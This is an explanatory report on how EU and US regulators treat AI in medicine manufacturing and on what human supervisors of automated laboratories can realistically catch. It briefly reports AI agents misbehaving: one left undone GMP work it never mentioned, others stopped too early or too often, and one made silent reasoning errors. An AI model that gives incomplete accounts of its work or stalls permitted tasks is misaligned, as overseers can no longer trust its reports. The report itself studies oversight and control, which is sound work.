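Annex 22 had no final text as of 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to finish the text by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending the final Annex 22 and revised Annex 11 to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication of Annex 22 in early 2027.

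The exclusions are the part most likely to change. In an interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafting group's main task was to decide whether to judge a model by its effect on patients and product instead of by whether it is deterministic. The EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July.

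Until the EU adopts Annex 22, manufacturers must follow existing GMP rules, which don't mention AI but still apply to it. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that current US and EU rules are flexible enough for AI if companies justify and control each use. Arnold & Porter is a law firm that advises such companies, but its argument fits how regulators have treated other software.

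### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA's approach starts from the decision that a model supports. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for judging whether a model's output is credible:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and the other evidence available.
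3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context.

Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose a camera model checks how full each vial is. Underfilled vials could harm patients, so the consequences are serious. If the company relies only on the model to decide which vials to release, the model's influence is high. If staff also weigh a sample from every batch, its influence is lower and the company may need less evidence about the model.

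If a model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence, test or train the model more thoroughly, add controls, change the model or abandon that use. The framework excludes no type of model outright, which is its main difference from the EU draft. It is also less predictable for companies, because people can disagree about how much evidence a given risk requires.

The document is not binding. The FDA labels it "Not for implementation", and the US health department still listed it as a draft in July 2026. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The FDA now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*, so a search for the final version may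 need the new term.

In January 2026, the US and EU agencies published ten joint principles for AI in medicines, which Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* describes as a non-binding framework. The principles include judging models by risk and managing them throughout their use. They don't settle whether a model may keep learning while it controls production.

### A warning letter about AI

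The GMP rules are binding, and in April 2026 the FDA applied them to a company's use of AI. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) calls this the first time the agency has cited a manufacturer for improper reliance on AI under these rules.

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) cites a Michigan maker of homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes, for failing to review documents written by AI agents. The company had told inspectors that it used the agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. The inspectors also found that the company had never validated its processes. It replied that it hadn't known validation was required because its AI agent never mentioned it.

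A reviewer who only checked the agent's documents for mistakes might not have noticed this either, because the problem was a missing activity. Noticing it required someone who knew the rules without relying on the agent. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for GMP work.

Inspectors also saw insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), an attorney says the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI. The letter concerns documents that an AI agent wrote, so it gives little guidance on how the FDA would treat a learned model that controls equipment.

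### One feed controller under both regimes

Suppose a company grows cells that produce an antibody. Each batch takes 14 days in a bioreactor, a tank that keeps the cells warm, stirred and supplied with oxygen. A machine-learning model reads the sensors every ten minutes and sets the sugar feed between 20 and 60 millilitres per hour. Too much or too little sugar can change both the antibody and how much of it the cells produce. After a year, the company switches growth medium suppliers and wants to retrain the model.

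Under the draft Annex 22, this is a critical use because the feed affects product quality. The original model is acceptable if it is static and deterministic and passes its tests. The company can't realistically replace testing with human review, since the model makes 2,016 decisions per batch. It should keep whole batches out of training and use them for testing, because readings taken ten minutes apart are nearly identical. It also needs to test the model in simulation and on real runs, because a model that predicts past batches well may still control new ones badly.

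The new medium requires an assessment even if the company doesn't retrain the model, because the process and the model's inputs have changed. If the company retrains the model, it also needs to evaluate the new version, normally with batches that neither version was trained on. Staff could first run the new version alongside the old one, as with a retrained inspection system, then approve and install it.

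The company may also need permission from the regulator. An approved design space is a range of conditions within which a manufacturer can adjust a process without seeking new approval. If the design space includes feeds of 20 to 60 millilitres per hour and the new model stays within it, the feed changes themselves need no new approval. A feed of 70 millilitres per hour would need approval. The company could also agree a change protocol with the regulator in advance, fixing the training data, tests and pass marks for future versions of the model. O'Connell's interview with Cuddy mentions both tools as part of the EU's existing system.

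In the US, the company must validate the process, and its quality unit must approve the change. If the company follows the FDA's draft guidance, it also reassesses the model's credibility. The model has a strong influence because it acts without human involvement, but tests of the finished antibody could catch some bad batches. Depending on the possible harm to the product, the company must get FDA approval before distributing product made with the change, notify the FDA, or include the change in an annual report.

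| Version of the controller | EU, with draft Annex 22 | US, with the FDA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Allowed after independent testing | Evidence depends on risk |
| Retrained between batches | Change control and probably a new test | Quality unit's approval, new credibility assessment and possibly FDA approval |
| Learns during a batch | Excluded | Not excluded, but the company has to show that it stays reliable as it changes |
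| Language model sets the feed | Excluded | Not excluded, but high influence calls for strong evidence |

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. It exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which should cover the planning software of most self-driving laboratories. If a company uses that software to run production, the exemption no longer applies. A general-purpose language model isn't built solely for research, so its provider has duties under the Act even when the customer is a laboratory.

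The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in electricity or water supply. The second is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The 2024 Act included machinery law in Annex I.

The feed controller probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because medicines law isn't on the list and keeping sugar at the right level doesn't normally protect people near the tank. A model that shuts off steam when the tank's pressure rises could be high-risk. An error in the feed might affect far more people, but GMP law deals with that.

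Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it in a safe state, which matters when a reaction still needs cooling after the robot stops. The article also requires measures to make them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

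The Digital Omnibus made the first substantive amendments to the EU AI Act in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. During the negotiations, lawmakers also considered regulating AI in machinery mainly through machinery law, so a robot maker should check the amended text before relying on the 2028 date.

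### Machinery and robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Machines with such systems built in need the same assessment if those systems perform safety functions. The assessment requirement applies to a program that learns when a robot arm should slow down near a person, but not to one that only learns which chemicals to mix. The regulation also says that a self-evolving control system must not cause a machine to act outside its defined task and movement space.

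The regulation excludes machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A one-off test rig may be excluded, but a standard robot arm in a permanent laboratory probably won't be.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools and surroundings. They deal with hazards such as speed, contact force and failure to stop. Standards are usually voluntary, but following them can help a manufacturer show that it complies with the law. ISO 10218 doesn't cover whether an experiment is safe, so a robot arm can meet both parts and still combine two incompatible chemicals.

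### Fixed models or controlled adaptation?

The best argument for fixed models is that evidence about them accumulates. By the same calculation as for laboratory runs, the company needs 59 passing batches in a row to be reasonably sure that at least 95% of the feed controller's batches will pass. At 20 batches a year, that takes about three years. A model that changed every month would have had about 36 versions by then, none of which would have controlled more than a couple of batches. Fixed models also make investigations easier. If a patient reports a problem, the manufacturer can rerun the model on the same readings to see what it did.

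Few manufacturers wait for 59 batches before selling a product. They rely mostly on measurements within each batch and on knowledge of the process, so keeping the model unchanged doesn't prove reliability by itself, though it does mean that later batches test the same model.

Industry's strongest objection is that a factory changes even when the model doesn't. The model can become less accurate as a result, and slow approval of updates can keep it running for longer. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation also opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies, and wanted the rules to depend on how a technology will be used and how critical that use is. Repeatability is a poor measure of risk, since a deterministic model can make the same dangerous mistake every time.

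Some factories already use adaptive controllers, such as the run-to-run controllers in chip plants, which adapt by a rule that engineers wrote and can analyse. A medicine maker could limit a learned controller in a similar way, perhaps by letting it correct the feed by up to 5% between batches. A separate program could enforce the limit, and staff could restore the controller's previous version if a batch went wrong. US law already lets medical device makers get a plan for future changes approved in advance.

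The evidence that would justify wider adaptation is harder to specify. In *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of the summer workshop, EMA asks experts how a manufacturer could validate an adaptive model and keep its safeguards effective as the model changes. It highlights uses where faults are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients, and asks whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards.

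The feed controller is a better candidate for adaptation than the vial inspection model. Staff test the antibody after the controller has acted, so they could catch a bad update before the product leaves. The inspection model may be the last check on each vial, so a bad update there could let defective medicine reach patients undetected.

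## What can human supervisors do, and how well do they do it?

The antibody maker's staff could catch a bad feed setting because they test the product after the controller has acted. Such testing is one of several jobs that people call oversight. These jobs require different information, skills and amounts of time, so a person who does one well may be unable to do another.

| Job | Information needed | Skill needed | Time available |
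|---|---|---|---|
| Set goals and limits | What result would be useful, and what the equipment can withstand | Knowledge of the science and its hazards | Hours or days, before the campaign |
| Approve protocols | Every step, amount and material, with the reason for anything unusual | Enough experience to do the experiment by hand | Minutes or hours, while the machines wait |
| Watch runs | Live readings and their normal ranges | Recognising a fault from small signs | Often seconds or minutes |
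| Repair faults | Which step failed, and the state of every sample | Practice with the equipment | Minutes, including the time to get there |
| Judge results | Raw data, controls and rival explanations | Expertise in the measurement | Days or months |
| Answer for the outcome | A record of who decided what, and why | Authority to stop the work or withdraw the result | As long as anyone relies on it |

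Software can help with the last job but can't take it over. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) holds the human researcher responsible for whatever an agent produces, and notes that most journals accept only human authors. Medicines law and the EU AI Act likewise assign duties to people and companies.

A person's correct diagnosis of a fault may not reach the program that chooses the experiments. In one campaign by Möller and colleagues, an agent looked for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. Two measurements failed, and the software recorded each as 180°, a very bad result. The experimentalist discovered that a light behind the droplet had moved slightly, so the image software couldn't find the droplet's outline, but nobody told the agent. The optimiser therefore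 learned to avoid two mixtures that were close to the best ones found so far. The agent later reclassified the failed measurements as missing data and restarted the search from the 18 valid results.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision is hard. It discusses industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and people took over when something went wrong. Designers often automated a task because they thought operators were unreliable, then left the operators with whatever was too difficult to automate.

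Taking manual control of a process requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves the process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Operators also usually take over when the process is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual.

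Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process's current state. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have time to do this.

A supervisor can't reliably check a computer's decisions as they happen if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look broadly acceptable. Asking operators to write down readings every hour doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

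Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither can prepare them for every fault, so training should teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice during normal work.

### Will young scientists learn to spot errors?

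da Silva and colleagues apply these ideas to self-driving laboratories. Their main concern is for scientists at the start of their careers. Today's supervisors learned by doing experiments by hand, so they may know how a pipette feels when something is wrong, or when to distrust a reading. People who train in automated laboratories may never acquire this knowledge. They might then trust a bad result because they can't see anything wrong with it.

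This is plausible and fits the A-Lab dispute, where it took chemists with long experience of crystal structures to notice the problems in the published graphs. But da Silva and colleagues present an opinion, with no new data on whether laboratory skills are declining. Their evidence that human oversight works is also weak, because one of their two success stories appears to be the A-Lab paper, which they criticise elsewhere in the article.

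They also worry that machines will produce results faster than scientists can review them. They want researchers to register their models and validation plans before important AI-driven studies, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. This would make it harder to change the definition of success after seeing the results, though somebody would still have to check the plans.

### Watching for rare faults

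Most experiments on monitoring come from fields other than laboratory automation. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces them to 1948, when Norman Mackworth reported that people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watched. *Ironies of Automation* cites this research to support its claim that even motivated people can't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes.

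The decline may occur because the observer becomes worse at distinguishing faults from normal readings, or becomes more reluctant to report faults. These problems call for different remedies. Shorter shifts or clearer displays may help a tired observer, but an observer who fears stopping a run for nothing may need a manager who doesn't blame people for false alarms.

People are slower to respond to rare targets and miss them more often, especially after a long time on the task, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. People who work with systems that almost never fail also tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots.

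Some psychologists think that the artificial tests cause much of the decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* disputes this, citing similar declines among drivers of automated cars and people who monitor surveillance systems. These studies are good evidence that laboratory supervisors will also miss faults, but they don't show how many faults, because a technician who walks around, refills reagents and looks at samples has a more varied job than someone watching a screen.

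### An active supervisor

Scientists can also guide an experiment as it runs, rather than step in only when it fails. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which ran for more than 50 hours in total. One scientist directed a team of agents, with separate agents to run the X-ray instrument, analyse the data and choose where on the sample to measure next. The scientist changed the goal as results came in, for example from finding the strongest signal to finding the boundary between two regions.

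The team then used language models to analyze the full message logs and identify who had made and corrected each error. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant, so errors were often discovered when one participant's work reached another. About half of all decisions also drew on another participant's input.

The audit can count only errors that somebody noticed, so these figures don't measure how good the scientist was at catching errors. Planting known errors would give a detection rate, as it does for inspection machines.

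### Taking over a robot by remote control

Wu and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (not the AutoDNA group) tested how well people could fix faults without entering the robot's workspace. Participants steered a six-jointed arm with a 3D mouse, a desktop knob that they could push, pull, tilt and twist, while watching video from a camera on the arm's wrist.

The team staged three faults. In one, the robot had stopped partway through moving a vial. In another, a vial holder was missing, and the participant had to find it and put it in place. In the third, the robot had dropped a vial, so the participant had to tilt the gripper, pick the vial up and put it in its holder.

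In the coupled control mode, the knob controlled all six directions of movement and rotation. In the decoupled mode, it controlled four, and separate keys controlled the other two rotations. Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts in total. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, pushed too hard, overextended or left its permitted area.

| | Coupled | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
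| Success, all faults | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Success, interrupted transfer | 71% | 86% |
| Average time to finish a successful repair | – | 25.6 seconds less than coupled |

The difference in time is fairly convincing. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 37 seconds, and the reported p-value of 0.031 is the lowest this test can give with six people, which implies that all six were faster in the decoupled mode. The difference in success is much less certain, because with about 43 attempts in each mode, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also report success gains of 15, 6 and 22 points for the three faults, which average about 14 and are hard to reconcile with the overall gain of 9.9.

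Even in the better mode, about one attempt in five failed. In a working laboratory, a failed repair could break another vial or damage an instrument. The participants were also ready at the controls, whereas a real supervisor would first have to notice the fault and work out what had happened.

A second study tested whether showing people a route helps them steer the arm. Eight people each made 12 attempts to move it around obstacles and line up the camera with a marker. They made the first six without guidance, then watched demonstrations of two routes and copied each three times. Guided attempts took about 40 seconds less on average, but this may be because the participants had already practised. Separating the effects of guidance and practice would have required half the participants to start with the guided attempts.

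Success rose with practice, from fewer than half of attempts in the first two rounds to all of them by the sixth. If a laboratory's robot drops a vial once a month, an operator who learns only from real faults will take six months to get that much practice, and will probably forget some of it in between. Staging six faults in one afternoon would be a cheap way to provide the same practice sooner.

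Remote repair is safer because nobody has to touch a spill or stand beside a moving arm. In another demonstration, an operator used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, sort glassware and throw away sharp waste. This shows the arm can do many kinds of task, but not how often it would succeed.

### A hundred alarms a day

If people can't watch reliably, software has to monitor the process and alert them when something looks wrong. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 steps a day and raises a false alarm on 1% of them. If each of those 100 false alarms takes three minutes to investigate, they take up five hours a day.

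If ten steps a day go wrong and the monitor catches nine, the supervisor gets nine real alarms and 100 false ones. A supervisor who has to dismiss about 11 false alarms for every real one may stop checking carefully.

The five hours of work that false alarms create each day would fit into one eight-hour shift if the alarms all came during it, but a laboratory that runs day and night will get two-thirds of them outside that shift. It can leave those runs paused until morning or have someone on call. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time people, who would together spend only 35 hours a week on false alarms.

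Sharing a supervisor among laboratories saves money but causes delays. If alarms arrive at random, an alarm in a single laboratory waits about 24 seconds on average before the supervisor is free to look at it. With four laboratories, handling alarms takes 20 hours a day and the average wait rises to seven and a half minutes. With five, it would take 25 hours a day, so even a supervisor working around the clock would fall steadily behind.

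Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the work to half an hour a day. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more faults, so a second automatic check is usually better. AEGIS, which monitors pipettes, uses a language model to check the 16% of wells that its first stage flags. If a person checked them instead, it would take 80 hours for every 10,000 wells monitored.

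### Do routine checks help?

Many researchers want people to direct this work permanently. Le Cong of Stanford University told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that self-driving laboratories are a bad idea. He wants scientists to set the objectives and constraints, control the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiments. He also recommends telling an AI that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Cong co-founded LabOS, which follows this approach, so he has an interest in its success. Helleckes and colleagues also expect people to stay involved, and would specify in advance when software may act and when it may only suggest.

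The case for human supervision is that people know things the software doesn't, such as what an experiment is for or that somebody has moved a light. They can also notice that the goal itself is wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that variation in how people work is an essential asset, because few safety measures would work without it.

The argument against routine checks is that they add delay and sometimes errors. If each experiment takes an hour and a person has to approve the next one, a laboratory with one eight-hour shift can run at most nine a day instead of 24. Möller and colleagues cite a search for catalysts in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes per experiment. An agent needed about an hour in total, and the laboratory ran experiments twice as fast with the agent. Bainbridge cites a study in which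 computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Reed and colleagues say agents commonly fail by stopping too early or too often, though they too want a person to approve harmful or irreversible actions.

Supervisors who must give frequent approvals can also start giving them without proper checks. *Safe-SDL* warns that this may happen as laboratories become faster and more complex. Approving each of the 10,000 daily steps would take one person almost 28 hours, even at ten seconds per step.

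*AlphaLab* (2026) reports that, in its developers' experience with agents that run computing experiments, a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments was enough to catch mistakes in strategy. In one campaign, an agent spent 14 of its 50 experiments on methods that did not improve the result. Such waste is tolerable when an experiment uses only computer time, but an agent running a laboratory could waste scarce material or hurt someone between checks.

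The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cong compares the scientist's job to choosing a car's destination, and doesn't want people to supervise every movement. He points out that self-driving cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers. Insurers can count crashes and miles, but laboratories rarely publish how many errors they made or how many steps they ran, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

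The catalyst study gives evidence both for and against letting an AI agent judge results during a campaign. The agent was much faster, but it tested a narrow range of recipes and made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The human experts explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average than the ones from two separate agent runs. Saving 34 hours of thought is not worthwhile if the resulting catalyst is worse, but two runs are too few to show that it usually would be.

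### Four questions to ask about a human in the loop

Four questions help to show whether a "human in the loop" can prevent harm: can they see the error, do they have time to act, can they undo the action, and how bad is the worst outcome? It is hard to judge a system's safety just from knowing that a person is in the loop.

| Case | Can a person see the error? | Is there time to act? | Can the action be undone? | Worst outcome |
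|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye-mixing run | Usually, in a photograph | Yes | Yes, by mixing again | Wasted dye and a wrong result |
| Pressurised reaction | Yes, on a gauge | A few minutes at most | Not after the vessel bursts | Serious injury |
| Pathogen experiment | Often not | Yes before it starts, but little after an escape | No | Infections outside the laboratory |
| Medicine batch | Partly, through tests | Yes, before release | Only before patients take it | Harm to many patients |

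Watching a run provides no protection if the person can't see the error or has no time to act. The person has to make the decision earlier, or an automatic device has to act instead. *Ironies of Automation* gives similar advice about shutdowns. A plant should shut down automatically if that is simple and cheap. An operator can shut it down by hand if the process can safely wait several minutes. If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't achieve that and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

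A dye-mixing run needs little supervision. Argonne's robots took just under four minutes per mixture, so checking every 20 mixtures would risk about 77 minutes of work. AEGIS's 13-second delay before halting a robot would hardly matter unless the robot was reusing a contaminated tip. Requiring approval for every mixture would slow the search and prevent almost no losses.

**A pressurised reaction** gives clear warning but little time. In the earlier example, the glass vessels burst at 10 bar. If the mixture heats by 5°C per minute, the pressure takes a little over two minutes to rise from 8 bar to 10. A supervisor who has just started a three-minute investigation of another alarm could be too late, and the supervisor in the staffing example is busy about a fifth of the time. A pressure switch should therefore cut the heating. People are more useful beforehand, when they can check the limit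 and that the vessel is the right one.

A pathogen experiment can look normal while it goes wrong. The robots may pipette perfectly while making a virus more dangerous, one of the scenarios that Helleckes and colleagues say laboratories must avoid. Biosafety experts therefore need to approve the organism, the aim and the permitted changes before the work starts, and they need the authority to refuse. If the software proposes a different aim halfway through, the work should stop until they have reviewed it. An escape may also stay hidden until somebody falls ill, so containment has to work even when nobody is watching.

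**A medicine batch** allows plenty of time for review, but the errors may be hard to see. The feed controller makes 2,016 decisions per batch. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, and every one might look reasonable. The person who decides whether to release the batch learns more from independent tests of the product, a list of unusual readings and a comparison with earlier batches. They also need the authority to reject an expensive batch. If a reviewer has approved 200 batches and never rejected one, the process may be excellent or the review may be a formality. The company can check by occasionally adding a practice record with a serious error and seeing whether the reviewer rejects it.
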